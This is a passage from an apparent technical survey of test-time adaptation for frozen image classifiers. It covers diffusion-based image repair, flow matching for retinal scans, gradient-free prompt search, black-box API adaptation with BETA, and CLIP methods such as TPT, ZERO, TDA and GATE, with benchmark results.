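In *Efficient Diffusion-Driven Corruption Editor for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024), Oh, Lee and colleagues train the diffusion model to repair images directly. They blend clean ImageNet photographs with fractals and other abstract patterns, then crop and recolour them. The model learns to recover the clean image from each damaged one, always with the instruction "Clean the image". It works on a compressed version of the picture, which saves time and memory. A second round of training cuts the process to four steps.

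Making four edited versions of an image and averaging the predictions takes 0.14 seconds, compared with 19.5 seconds for DDA on the same hardware. With a ResNet-50, four edits gave 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet-C, three points more than DDA. One edit gave 27.5%, and eight gave 34.2%. With Swin-T, four edits were about as accurate as DDA.

The editor removes much of the fog and low contrast that DDA leaves behind. The ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 19.1% to 35.2% in fog and from 3.6% to 30.6% at low contrast. On ImageNet-C-bar it rose from 25.8% to 47.1%, and Swin-T's from 44.2% to 55.8%. Some of this improvement may come from the training patterns, since several of its corruptions also lay abstract textures over the picture. The editor also started from Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on billions of pictures, so it had learned from far more than the source data.

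The editor is fast enough to use on video. Repairing a three-second clip takes about 10 seconds, compared with almost 20 minutes for DDA, and the repairs raised an action-recognition network's accuracy on corrupted clips from 51.4% to 64.3%. Combining editing with changes to the weights can improve accuracy further. DeYO, the entropy method with an image filter, scored 48.6% on ImageNet-C by itself and 51.6% with the editor. Even without the editor, DeYO scored well above anything regeneration achieved for a frozen ResNet-50.

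Editing made pixelated and heavily compressed images slightly harder to classify. Oh and colleagues also report failures on photographs of real fog and raindrops, despite the gains on synthetic fog. Good results on ImageNet-C are therefore weak evidence that a method can handle real weather.

### Scans from a different machine

Differences between medical scanners cause a natural shift that matters in practice. *Test-Time Adaptation in Optical Coherence Tomography Using Trajectory-Aligned Time-Independent Flow* (Hucke, Pinetz and colleagues, 2026) studies this shift in cross-sectional scans of the retina. Its frozen networks outline signs of disease and are meant for scans from a high-quality machine, the Spectralis. The test scans come from two noisier machines, the Cirrus and the Topcon.

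They use flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which a network learns to move along a straight line from noise to a clean image:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,y ,$$

where $z_0$ is pure noise, $y$ is a clean scan, and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. They treat the test scan as a point partway along this line, with its own grain as the noise. Real grain differs from the noise in training, so they first adjust the scan's brightness values to match the average distribution of generated images at that point. They also don't tell the network how noisy the scan is, because any figure they supplied would probably be wrong.

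The table gives average Dice scores:

| Scans and task | Unadapted | Tent | DDA | Flow matching, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cirrus, fluid and detachment | 39.1 | 50.5 | 40.3 | 58.6 |
| Topcon, fluid and detachment | 40.0 | 45.0 | 34.1 | 51.0 |
| Topcon, tissue loss | 43.7 | 48.6 | 53.2 | 56.1 |

DDA helped with tissue loss, which tends to cover a broad area, but worsened the Topcon scores for fluid and detachment. Hucke and colleagues point out that its low-pass filter can blur or remove small lesions. In their own method, much of the improvement came from a simple statistical correction, matching the brightness values. On Cirrus scans, this raised the score of ordinary flow matching from 50.8 to 56.0, and withholding the noise level raised it to 58.6. A network trained on labelled Cirrus scans scored 61.6.

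Each cross-section takes 2.2 seconds, so processing a scan of 128 cross-sections one at a time would take almost five minutes, which may be acceptable in a clinic but not in a car.

### Invented evidence

A 2026 survey by Niu and colleagues warns that regeneration may alter content that the task depends on. A diffusion model fills in missing details with plausible ones, whereas errors from a filter or a brightness shift usually leave an image looking odd.

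Suppose blur has made two breeds of dog indistinguishable, and nine in ten source photographs that fit the blurred image show the more common breed. A well-calibrated classifier would give the two breeds probabilities of 90% and 10%. But the diffusion model generates one sharp dog, usually of the more common breed, and the classifier may then give that breed a probability of 99%. If the real dog belongs to the rarer breed, the classifier will probably be wrong with high confidence. Generating ten images would reveal the uncertainty, since about one would show the rarer breed. This may partly explain why averaging several edits helped Oh and colleagues. However, the nine-to-one odds come from the source data, so even the average would be misleading in a town where the rarer breed is popular.

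In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) deliberately produced this kind of error with brain tumours. They trained networks to convert one type of MRI scan (Flair) into another (T1). One of their methods was CycleGAN, which trains a converter against a second network that learns to distinguish converted scans from real ones. CycleGAN also requires that converting a scan to the other type and back returns the original.

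Cohen and colleagues trained CycleGAN on Flair scans, half of which showed tumours, and on T1 scans whose share of tumours they varied from 0% to 100% across eleven values. They also trained two methods that learn from matched pairs of scans, so the share of tumours varied in both types together. They converted 300 new scans with each of the 33 resulting models. A separate classifier, with 80% accuracy, labelled each converted scan as showing a tumour or not.

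With CycleGAN, the share of converted scans that appeared to show a tumour rose with the share of tumour scans in the T1 training data. A model trained only on healthy T1 scans removed tumours, and one trained only on T1 scans with tumours added them to healthy brains. Requiring that each converted scan convert back to the original didn't prevent this, because a converter can store the information it needs for the reverse conversion elsewhere in the image. The most stable method minimized the pixel-by-pixel difference between matched scans, but it too failed on tumours when its training data contained none.

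*Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, notes that if tumours are more common in one set of scans, the second network can use them to tell the sets apart, so the converter does better by adding or removing them. Chance also affects the output. In *Cross-modal tumor segmentation using generative blending augmentation and self training* (2023), retraining CycleGAN with identical settings produced unacceptable variations in how the same tumours looked.

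Diffusion models also learn to reproduce the distribution of their training images, though they don't train against a second network. In a minor case reported by Gao and colleagues, the diffusion model added details to a clean photograph of a peacock. Hucke and colleagues acknowledge that their method could in theory invent structures, since nothing ties its output to the original scan after the start, but say they saw no such cases. An invented lesion would lower their Dice scores, but so would an ordinary mistake in outlining, and the scores can't distinguish the two. They had scans of 40 patients from both the Topcon and the Spectralis, which would allow a direct search for invented lesions. For these pairs they report a measure of overall similarity between the two sets of images, which can't reveal one extra lesion in one patient.

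### Inspecting the altered image

Gao and colleagues warn that a diffusion model may impose the biases of its source data on the target data and may lose important or sensitive attributes. In a hospital, the model could redraw an unusual patient's scan to look like the scans in the training set. They argue that people can at least look at the altered images, whereas changes to a model's weights are much harder to interpret, but add that inspecting them takes diligence and better automatic checks.

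This advantage holds only if the person checking also sees the original. A converted scan without its tumour looks like a healthy brain, and Cohen and colleagues had to mark some of the added tumours with arrows because they were hard to spot. Even a side-by-side comparison can miss the problem. The clean photographs that Guo and colleagues regenerated looked unchanged, but a classifier's accuracy on them fell by more than 20 points. Comparing the classifier's answers on the original and regenerated images is an automatic check that takes almost no extra computation. If the answers differ, someone can look at both images, but both answers may be wrong even when they agree.

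## Searching for a prompt without gradients, on a device or through an API

Quantised models and web services don't provide the gradients needed to tune a prompt by gradient descent. An adaptation method can instead try several prompts, score each one with a proxy objective, and use the scores to choose what to try next. This only requires running the classifier forwards, but every trial requires another run. A prompt can also score well while making the answers worse.

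### Forward-optimization adaptation

Niu and colleagues designed their forward-only method, forward-optimization adaptation (FOA), for vision transformers. Besides the patch vectors, these networks have a class token, an extra vector whose final value determines the predicted category. FOA inserts a prompt of three more vectors before the first layer. Each vector has 768 numbers, so the search must set 2,304 numbers.

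FOA also needs stored source statistics, in this case the mean and standard deviation of the class token at every layer. Thirty-two unlabelled images are enough to estimate them for ImageNet. FOA then handles each batch of 64 test images as follows:

1. Draw 28 candidate prompts from a normal distribution with centre $m$, step size $\tau$ and covariance $\Sigma$.
2. Run the whole batch through the model once with each candidate.
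3. Score each candidate.
4. Move $m$ towards the best-scoring candidates, and adjust $\tau$ and $\Sigma$ to favour the directions in which they lay.
5. Answer with the predictions that the best candidate gave.

Steps 1 and 4 are a standard search method called CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). It uses only the ranking of the candidates, so it needs no gradient. The score of a prompt $v$, where lower is better, is

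$$L(v) = \sum_{x} H\bigl(p(x,v)\bigr) + \lambda \sum_{i} \Bigl( \|\mu_i(v)-\mu_i^{s}\| + \|\sigma_i(v)-\sigma_i^{s}\| \Bigr).$$

The first sum is the total prediction entropy over the batch. The second measures how far the class token's mean and standard deviation at each layer $i$ are from the stored source values.

FOA also shifts the class token after the last layer by the difference between its average on the source data and its running average on the test images. This is nearly the same as recentring inside the network.

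On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, FOA raised the accuracy of ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer, from 55.5% to 66.3%, compared with 59.6% for Tent. FOA used 832 MB of memory, only 13 MB more than the model uses alone and about a sixth of what Tent used. Much of the accuracy gap came from fog, where Tent's accuracy fell from 65.7% to 2.3% while FOA's rose to 73.4%. Over the other fourteen corruptions, Tent averaged 63.7% and FOA 65.8%. On ImageNet-R the two methods were nearly equal, with 63.9% for Tent and 63.8% for FOA.

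FOA also brought the model's confidence closer to its accuracy. The average gap between the two was 3.2 points with FOA, 10.5 without adaptation and 18.5 with Tent.

FOA raised the accuracy of an 8-bit version of the model from 54.1% to 63.5%, higher than the full-precision model reached with Tent. At 6 bits, FOA raised accuracy from 47.7% to 55.8%. Niu and colleagues estimated that the 8-bit version needs 208 MB of memory by dividing the full-precision figure by four.

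FOA's main drawback is that it is slow. Processing 50,000 images on one graphics card took 119 seconds without adaptation, 259 seconds with Tent and 3,386 seconds with FOA. With two candidates per batch instead of 28, FOA took 255 seconds and matched Tent's accuracy.

### What the search contributes

FOA differs from Tent in what it changes, how it optimises and what it optimises. Niu and colleagues also tested other combinations, leaving out the final shift of the class token:

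| What changes | Optimiser | Objective | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | | 55.5% |
| Normalisation layers (Tent) | Gradients | Entropy | 59.6% |
| Normalisation layers | Gradients | Entropy and source statistics | 70.5% |
| Prompt | Gradients | Entropy | 50.7% |
| Prompt | Gradients | Entropy and source statistics | 64.6% |
| Prompt | CMA-ES | Entropy | 44.9% |
| Prompt | CMA-ES | Entropy and source statistics | 65.4% |

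FOA's advantage over Tent comes from its objective. With the same objective, changing the normalisation layers by gradient descent works better than any prompt, so someone who can change the weights has little reason to search for a prompt if accuracy is the goal. Searching for a prompt works about as well as optimising one with gradients.

Entropy alone made the model worse with either optimiser. The source statistics alone gave 63.4% accuracy, and adding entropy raised this to 65.4% and cut the gap between confidence and accuracy from 9.4 points to 3.3. Entropy seems to help once another term keeps the features near their source values.

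The experiments favoured FOA by taking the source statistics from the clean ImageNet validation images, because ImageNet-C consists of corrupted copies of those same images. The effect is probably small, since a few dozen images give a good enough estimate, but a real user would have to compute the statistics from different images.

Matching statistics also makes FOA vulnerable to label shift. When the test images arrived sorted by class, its accuracy fell from 66.3% to 62.1%, still above Tent's 60.2%. A single image has no standard deviation to match, so when images arrive one at a time, FOA stores their features and updates the prompt after every few images. Updating after every four images worked slightly better than updating after every 64 (62.1% against 61.5% on Gaussian noise), because the search took more steps.

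The method suits transformers much better than convolutional networks. In a transformer, every patch can attend to the inserted vectors. A ResNet-50 has no sequence to insert them into, so Niu and colleagues used a small convolution to produce a pattern that they added to the image. On Gaussian noise, this raised accuracy from 3.0% to 22.6%, while Tent reached 29.4%.

### Estimating a gradient from two runs

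Running the model 28 times per image is too slow for many devices. With only two runs, CMA-ES learns very little, because a ranking of two candidates shows only which one is better. The method of Deng and colleagues also uses the size of the difference. It runs the model once normally and once after nudging all the adjustable numbers in a random direction. If the score gets worse, it moves them the opposite way, and it moves them further when the change in score is larger.

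The method's objective is essentially the same as FOA's, but it adjusts parameters in the normalisation layers, so the model isn't strictly frozen. The method also keeps a library of earlier corrections. When the test images change character, it stores the current correction and starts a new one, and it learns how much weight to give each stored correction. The library holds at most 32 corrections. When it is full, the method deletes the older of the two most similar ones.

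Deng and colleagues ran through the 15 corruptions ten times without resetting anything. The table gives ViT-Base's accuracy in the last round, with both methods limited to two runs per image:

| Precision | Unadapted | FOA | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 54.2% | 58.2% | 62.8% |
| 6-bit | 47.7% | 51.3% | 56.3% |
| 4-bit | 48.0% | 50.9% | 53.4% |

The 4-bit model starts out slightly ahead of the 6-bit one because a different program quantised it. At 8 bits, their method was 59.7% accurate in the first round. By the tenth, its accuracy had reached 62.8% with the library but only 60.2% without it, so most of the later improvement came from reusing old corrections. FOA's accuracy, when it was limited to two runs, barely changed over the ten rounds.

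Quantisation can also cause a problem specific to prompts. Some quantised models use a separate rounding scale for each position in the sequence, so vectors added after deployment have no preset scale. On one such model, a quantised Vision Mamba, FOA with two runs raised accuracy only from 43.7% to 43.9%. The method of Deng and colleagues, which inserts no vectors, reached 47.0%.

*FOZO* applies gradient estimation to the prompt, so the weights stay fixed. It nudges the prompt $v$ by $\epsilon Z$ in both directions, where $Z$ is a random vector with standard normal entries, and estimates the gradient as

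$$\hat g = \frac{L(v+\epsilon Z)-L(v-\epsilon Z)}{2\epsilon}\,Z .$$

For a small $\epsilon$, the fraction is close to $g\cdot Z$, where $g$ is the true gradient. The average of $(g\cdot Z)Z$ over random directions is exactly $g$, so the estimate is right on average, but any single estimate is very noisy. With 2,304 numbers, the cosine similarity between one estimate and the true gradient is typically about 0.02, so the two are almost perpendicular. Averaging 14 estimates, which takes 28 runs, raises it only to about 0.08. The method can still make progress if the score depends mainly on a few directions, and the convergence proof in *FOZO* assumes this.

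FOZO also varies the size of the nudge. It starts large, to explore, and shrinks by 10% with each batch. If the score becomes more than 5% worse than its running average, which suggests that the images have changed, the nudge returns to its original size.

The main test used 5,000 images per corruption and never reset the prompt. ViT-Base, at 55.6% without adaptation, reached these accuracies:

| Runs per image | FOA | Deng and colleagues | FOZO |
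|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.1% | 58.6% | 59.5% |
| 28 | 61.3% | 61.8% | 62.7% |

These figures are lower than FOA's 66.3% partly because each method had a tenth as many images to learn from. The supplement to *FOZO* reports 66.6% for FOZO, 65.7% for FOA and 65.4% for the method of Deng and colleagues in a test where adaptation restarted for each corruption and every method had 1,400 seconds. FOZO's lead is consistent but only about one point.

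A version of FOZO that used entropy alone still raised accuracy by 2.2 points, whereas using entropy alone had lowered FOA's accuracy by more than 10. So minimising entropy through a prompt doesn't always end in collapse. The size of the search's steps and how it chooses them probably matter, although the two experiments also used different numbers of images and reset the prompt at different times.

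### Models behind an API

FOA and FOZO are grey-box methods, so neither works through an ordinary web service. In *Adapting in the Dark*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026) study services that accept an image and return only class probabilities. They note that providers often withhold the logits because these make a model easier to copy. Every request also costs money, so the number of calls matters as much as the accuracy.

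Correcting the predictions after the model returns them requires no extra calls. LAME, a 2022 method, adjusts the predicted probabilities for a batch so that similar images get similar labels, while keeping each prediction close to the original. But it can only use what the model has already extracted from the images, and it measures similarity from features, which a strict API wouldn't return. Niu and colleagues point out that LAME isn't very effective unless the class frequencies have shifted. In a shuffled test like ImageNet-C, an image's neighbours mostly belong to other classes, so some loss of accuracy is unsurprising.

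A user can also send several altered copies of each image and average the answers, or first clean up the image with a diffusion method such as DDA. But the user pays for every copy sent, and DDA is slow.

That leaves searching for a pattern of pixels to add to every image. Without source statistics, the search has to rely on entropy. On low-contrast images, a CMA-ES search reduced ViT-Base's accuracy from 32.6% to 4.1%. Two searches that estimate gradients from differences in entropy reduced it to 26.8% and 12.7%.

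Zhang and colleagues explain that the search finds patterns that corrupt the image's content and produce confident wrong answers. A washed-out photograph gives the network only a faint signal about the object, which an added pattern can easily obscure. If the network then responds to the pattern and gives every image the same confident answer, entropy falls just as it would if the picture had become clearer, so the search can't distinguish the two cases.

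FOA failed even more severely when it used entropy alone as its score, with 0.6% accuracy at low contrast. In frost, its accuracy fell from 62.5% to 11.9%. In fog, however, it rose from 65.7% to 72.2%, so a user who tested the method only in fog would have missed these failures.

### Borrowing gradients from a local model

Zhang and colleagues' own method, BETA, runs a small classifier on the user's computer and uses its gradients to tune a 16-pixel-wide frame around the image for the remote model. The frame has 39,936 adjustable numbers. In the main experiments, the local model is ViT-Small, with 22 million weights, and the remote model is ViT-Base, with 87 million.

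Tuning the frame only for the local model doesn't work. To check this, the researchers used temporary access to the remote model to compare the two models' entropy gradients. The cosine similarity was about 0.0006, so a change that makes the local model more confident has almost no systematic effect on the remote model's confidence.

BETA therefore sends the framed image to both models and mixes the local prediction $p_S$ with the remote prediction $p_B$:

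$$p_H = \alpha\,p_S + (1-\alpha)\,p_B ,$$

with $\alpha = 0.4$. It then lowers the entropy of the mixture. By the same identity that applies to averaging predictions over altered copies, this entropy splits into

$$H(p_H) = \alpha H(p_S) + (1-\alpha) H(p_B) + \mathrm{JS}_\alpha(p_S \,\|\, p_B),$$

$$\mathrm{JS}_\alpha(p_S \,\|\, p_B) = \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p_S \,\|\, p_H) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_B \,\|\, p_H).$$

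The last term, a weighted Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the models agree and grows as they diverge. BETA can't compute how the remote prediction depends on the frame, so it treats $p_B$ as a constant when it takes the gradient. The middle term then has zero gradient, and BETA optimizes the frame to make the local model confident without moving its prediction away from the remote model's.

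For example, suppose the local model gives 60% cat and 40% dog, while the remote model gives 20% cat and 80% dog. Lowering the local entropy alone would push the local model towards "cat". The table shows what happens to the mixture, in nats, if the local model becomes certain of either answer:

| Local prediction | Local entropy × 0.4 | Remote entropy × 0.6 | JS term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
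| 60% cat | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| 100% cat | 0 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| 100% dog | 0 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.37 |

Certainty about "cat" removes the local entropy but increases the disagreement by more, so the total rises and the gradient points towards "dog". This restraint on the frame is only as reliable as the remote model's answer. If the remote model is confidently wrong, the disagreement term pulls the frame towards the wrong class. Zhang and colleagues say that no method limited to one call should be expected to fix this failure.

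When $\alpha$ is small, the objective is close to the remote model's own entropy, but hardly any of it can be optimised through the local model. Raising $\alpha$ makes optimisation easier, but at large values it mostly benefits the local model. Values from 0.3 to 0.5 worked about equally well.

The Jensen–Shannon term isn't enough by itself. With the mixture objective and no other safeguard, ViT-Base's average accuracy was 51.6%, below the 55.5% of the unadapted model. In five runs at low contrast, accuracy either drifted downwards or collapsed. BETA adds two safeguards:

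- It skips images on which the local model is close to guessing, and gives more weight to those on which it is confident.
- It penalises the frame for changing the local model's prediction from what it was on the original image.

Skipping images alone raised average accuracy to 60.2%, the penalty alone to 59.7%, and both together to 62.6%. BETA takes one gradient step per batch, which also updates the local model's normalisation layers, so only the remote model stays frozen.

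### BETA compared with the alternatives

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, with ViT-Base as the remote model:

| Method | Calls per image | Average accuracy | Accuracy at low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1 | 55.5% | 32.6% |
| LAME | 1 | 54.1% | 24.7% |
| Averaging over altered copies | 64 | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| DDA | 2 | 56.9% | 40.6% |
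| CMA-ES search for a pixel pattern | 16 | 54.5% | 4.1% |
| FOA scored by entropy alone (needs internal access) | 28 | 44.9% | 0.6% |
| BETA | 1 | 62.6% | 53.4% |

BETA had the best average of the methods that need only an API, and it improved accuracy on all fifteen corruptions. DDA was better on noise, with 64.7% on Gaussian noise against BETA's 60.5%, but it cut accuracy on fog from 65.7% to 45.0%. Methods with more access can do better. ETA, which updates the normalisation layers on selected images, averaged 65.8%, and FOA with its source statistics reached 66.3%.

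BETA also has the advantage of a second trained classifier, which the other methods in the table lack. Some of its gain could come from combining two models, especially since the published algorithm can take its final answer from either the remote prediction or the mixture. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adapting the local model separately and averaging its predictions with the remote model's, which gave 57.1%. The local model adapted with Tent reached 51.9%. So on corrupted images, most of the gain seems to come from the frame.

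A weaker helper still works, though less well. BETA reached 60.8% with a ResNet-50 that scored 24.2% on these images, and 58.2% with ViT-Tiny, which has 6 million weights and scored 21.4%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that changes that make an image easier for one network also move it closer to the ordinary images both networks learned from. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it directly.

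Another result suggests that the local model's knowledge matters more in some settings. With CLIP as the remote model, BETA raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which have no corruption to repair, from 66.7% to 77.5%. CLIP learned from pictures and captions, while the local model is a classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels. That training probably accounts for much of the gain, and a user with an unusual task wouldn't have such labels.

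For such tasks, Zhang and colleagues build the local classifier from a public CLIP model and the names of the classes. This raised CLIP's accuracy on satellite photographs from 42.0% to 53.3%. The accuracy of a medical version of CLIP on skin lesions rose only from 60.9% to 62.1%. They attribute the smaller gain to specialised class names that the public model represents poorly.

### The cost of each call

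Zhang and colleagues also tested BETA on Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service that charged $0.0032 per request. On low-contrast images, BETA gained 5.2 points for about $0.40, while a search without gradients cost more than $100 for a similar gain. If the search made 16 calls per image, as in the other experiments, $100 paid for about 2,000 images. In that case, the search cost more both because it made more calls per image and because it needed many more images.

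The $0.40 result comes from only about 120 images, so the gain of 5.2 points means about six more correct answers. In a larger, more convincing test with $5 for each of the 15 corruptions, enough for about 1,500 images each, average accuracy rose from 44.3% to 54.7%. LAME lowered it from 44.3% to 43.2%.

The local model adds about 3 milliseconds to the 45 that a call takes, but it needs about 2.6 GB of memory and a computer that can calculate gradients. It therefore suits a server or desktop computer better than the small devices FOA was designed for.

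Using a single call also means that the remote model never receives the original image. BETA can check whether the frame has changed the local model's answer, but it can't check this for the remote model or fall back on that model's answer to the original image. Sending the original image as well would allow both, but it would double the price.

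## Image-and-text models: tuned prompts, multiple views and stored examples

CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with short descriptions in text. An image encoder turns the photograph into a vector $v$. For each class $k$, a text encoder turns a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" into a vector $t_k$. OpenAI trained the two encoders together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. The class probabilities are

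$$p_k = \frac{\exp(100\cos(v,t_k))}{\sum_j \exp(100\cos(v,t_j))},$$

where the factor of about 100 was learned in training. If a photograph has a similarity of 0.28 to the dog description and 0.25 to the cat description, the scores are 28 and 25, which gives "dog" 95%.

The text is therefore a second input, and adaptation can change it while both encoders stay frozen. Its wording affects accuracy. Averaging the text vectors of 80 hand-written phrasings raised one CLIP model's accuracy from 57.2% to 59.4% on four variants of ImageNet. The variants were ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-V2, which is a newer collection of ordinary photographs.

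### Tuning the prompt on one image

That comparison comes from Shu, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, who proposed choosing the prompt separately for every test image. Their method, test-time prompt tuning (TPT), works as follows:

1. Make 63 random crops of the image, which gives 64 views including the original.
2. Classify every view with the prompt "a photo of a".
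3. Keep the 10% of views with the lowest prediction entropy, since a crop may have cut the object out of the picture.
4. Average the class probabilities of these views and compute the entropy of the average.
5. Take one gradient step on the four vectors that represent the words "a photo of a", to lower that entropy.
6. Classify the original image with the tuned prompt, then reset the prompt.

After step 5, the four vectors no longer correspond to any words. The gradient passes back through the text encoder, so TPT needs white-box access.

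TPT raised average accuracy on the four variants to 60.8%. The largest gain was on ImageNet-A, from 47.9% to 54.8%. On ten specialised tasks, such as recognising flowers, aircraft and textures, it raised the average from 63.6% to 65.1%, only half a point above the average for the hand-written phrasings. Shu and colleagues tried tuning the text encoder, the image encoder or the whole model instead. Tuning the prompt helped most and tuning the image encoder helped least.

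### Voting without tuning

*Frustratingly Easy Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Farina, Franchi and colleagues, 2024) argues that most of the benefit is already present at step 4, before any tuning. Its method, ZERO, makes the same 64 views, keeps the 30% with the most confident predictions, and counts each one's top class as a vote.

Farina and colleagues consider the case where entropy minimization succeeds completely, so that one class ends with all the probability in the averaged prediction. If the update takes less probability from the initial top class than that class had, the class still has some left, so it must be the one that ends with all of it. The proof doesn't strictly cover TPT, because one gradient step doesn't bring the entropy anywhere near zero. But Farina and colleagues also counted how often TPT's step left the top class of the average unchanged. It did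 so for 95.7% of ImageNet images, and for between 91.2% and 96.8% on the four variants. Even among the most uncertain tenth of ImageNet images, the share was above 82%.

TPT takes its final answer from the original image. It improves on plain CLIP because tuning the prompt tends to move that answer towards the one the crops already gave. Voting across the crops uses their answer directly.

The other half of the argument is that the crops' joint answer is better than a single prediction. With two classes and $N$ independent views, each wrong with probability $\epsilon$, a majority vote is wrong with probability

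$$\sum_{k=\lfloor N/2\rfloor+1}^{N} \binom{N}{k}\,\epsilon^k(1-\epsilon)^{N-k}.$$

If 19 views are each wrong 40% of the time, independently of one another, their majority vote is wrong about 19% of the time. Real crops overlap and share mistakes, so the true benefit is smaller. Under the same assumption, if each view is wrong 60% of the time, voting raises the error rate to 81%.

ZERO averaged 63.7% on ImageNet and its four variants, compared with 62.4% for TPT and 59.1% without adaptation. ZERO took 0.06 seconds per image and 1.4 GB of memory, while TPT took 0.57 seconds and 17.7 GB. Much of TPT's time and memory goes to recomputing the text vectors of all 1,000 classes for every image. On the ten specialised tasks, TPT was slightly ahead, with 64.8% against 64.2%.

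On EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs, voting instead lowered CLIP's accuracy from 42.0% on whole images to 34.3%. CLIP classified only 35.2% of the confident crops correctly. For one picture of a forest, it labelled the three most confident crops "highway or road", with 73% to 76% confidence. Across nine other specialised datasets, the more accuracy CLIP lost on crops, the less voting helped (a rank correlation of −0.95).

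Both methods rely on entropy to choose the crops. In a controlled comparison of more than 20 methods, *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of −0.93 between a batch's entropy and its accuracy. Removing the confidence filter lowered TPT's accuracy by about 3 points. But *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (2026) reports that although entropy is good at ranking correct views above incorrect ones across all test images, it does no better than chance on reducible errors, the mistakes that could still be corrected. The overall correlation may mostly reflect the difference between easy and hard images.

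### A cache of earlier images

TPT and ZERO process each image independently. TDA, introduced in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Karmanov, Guan and colleagues, 2024), instead caches the feature vectors of earlier test images, each with a pseudo-label. It corrects the class scores without gradients after the encoders have run, so it is closer to output correction than to input adaptation in the strict sense.

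TDA has two caches. The positive cache holds images that CLIP classified confidently, and raises the score of a class when the new image resembles images stored under it. The negative cache holds uncertain images with labels for classes they probably don't belong to, and lowers scores in the same way. *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the rule, which for class $k$ amounts to

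$$s_k = z_k + \sum_{i \in P_k} A(v\cdot q_i) - \sum_{j \in N_k} A(v\cdot q_j).$$

Here $z_k$ is CLIP's own score, $P_k$ and $N_k$ are the entries with label $k$ in the two caches, $q$ is a stored feature vector, and $A$ is a function that grows with similarity.

Stored examples can help where crops don't. In tests by Huang and colleagues, TDA raised accuracy on EuroSAT from 42.0% to 54.1%, while ZERO lowered it to 37.2%. Several stored satellite pictures of forests show what forests look like from above, which no crop of a single picture can do.

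A confident mistake does the opposite. Suppose CLIP sees a husky in snow, calls it a wolf with 95% confidence, and the positive cache stores it as a wolf. More huskies in snow follow, and CLIP by itself gets each of them right, with "husky" ahead of "wolf" by 0.6, or 65% to 35%. Take $A(s) = 2\exp(-5(1-s))$, with constants chosen only for illustration, and let the mislabelled husky be the only relevant entry:

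| Similarity to the stored husky | Added to "wolf" | Probability of "husky" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.56 | 28% | Wolf |
| 0.90 | 1.21 | 35% | Wolf |
| 0.80 | 0.74 | 47% | Wolf |
| 0.60 | 0.27 | 58% | Husky |

The stored mistake does the most harm to the images that most resemble it, which are also those on which CLIP was most likely to need help. An equally similar husky stored under the right label would exactly cancel the error. But if snow caused the mistake, CLIP's confident labels for other huskies in snow may be wrong too. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the accuracy of cache methods depends strongly on how reliable the stored entries are.

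### Weighing stored evidence by reliability

*GATE* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) limits how much the stored images can change an answer. It first runs CLIP on the entire unlabelled test set. For each class, it selects up to 20 images to which CLIP gives the highest probability of that class, computed over each image's five most likely classes. It summarises these images by their mean feature vector and a covariance matrix shared by all classes. It summarises several text descriptions of the class in a similar way.

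On a second pass, GATE scores how well each image fits the text summary ($h^T_k$) and the image summary ($h^I_k$), and combines the two:

$$h_k = (1-\omega_k)\,h^T_k + \omega_k\,h^I_k, \qquad \omega_k = \frac{n_k}{n_k+20}\,r_k .$$

$r_k$ is the average probability over the selected images, and $n_k$ is the sum of those probabilities. Twenty images with an average of 0.9 give $n_k = 18$ and a weight of 0.43. Five images with an average of 0.4 give $n_k = 2$ and a weight of 0.04, so the result depends almost entirely on the text. With at most 20 images, the weight cannot exceed one half. GATE then adds a limited correction based on $h_k$ to CLIP's original scores.

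CLIP's accuracy averaged 61.2% on six datasets. Adding the text summaries raised it to 62.6%, adding the image summaries without the weights raised it to 64.1%, and adding the weights raised it to 65.3%. On ImageNet and three of its variants, GATE reached 65.7%, compared with 58.6% for CLIP and 63.7% for ZERO. However, GATE works offline, while ZERO needs only one image at a time.

The weights measure how much evidence there is and how confident CLIP was, but not whether the labels are right. Twenty huskies confidently labelled "wolf" would get a high weight. MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested GATE's tolerance for errors by moving 40% of the pseudo-labelled evidence to random wrong classes. On a dataset of human actions, accuracy fell from 72.6% to 66.1%, still just above CLIP's 65.6%. This is a fairly mild test, because random errors scatter over many classes, while errors with a common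 cause, such as snow, would concentrate in one class.

In the same experiments, voting over crops failed badly on SigLIP, another image-and-text model. ZERO cut SigLIP's average accuracy on the ten specialised tasks from 73.3% to 50.3%, while GATE raised it to 77.8%. Farina and colleagues had chosen ZERO's settings using CLIP, so different settings might avoid some of that loss.

### Confidence after adaptation

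A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

Unadapted CLIP does well on this measure. Farina and colleagues then measured the error on the confident crops that TPT would keep:

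| Test set | Whole images | Confident crops |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.9 | 13.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 3.0 | 15.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 3.6 | 9.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 4.9 | 20.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 8.3 | 22.2 |

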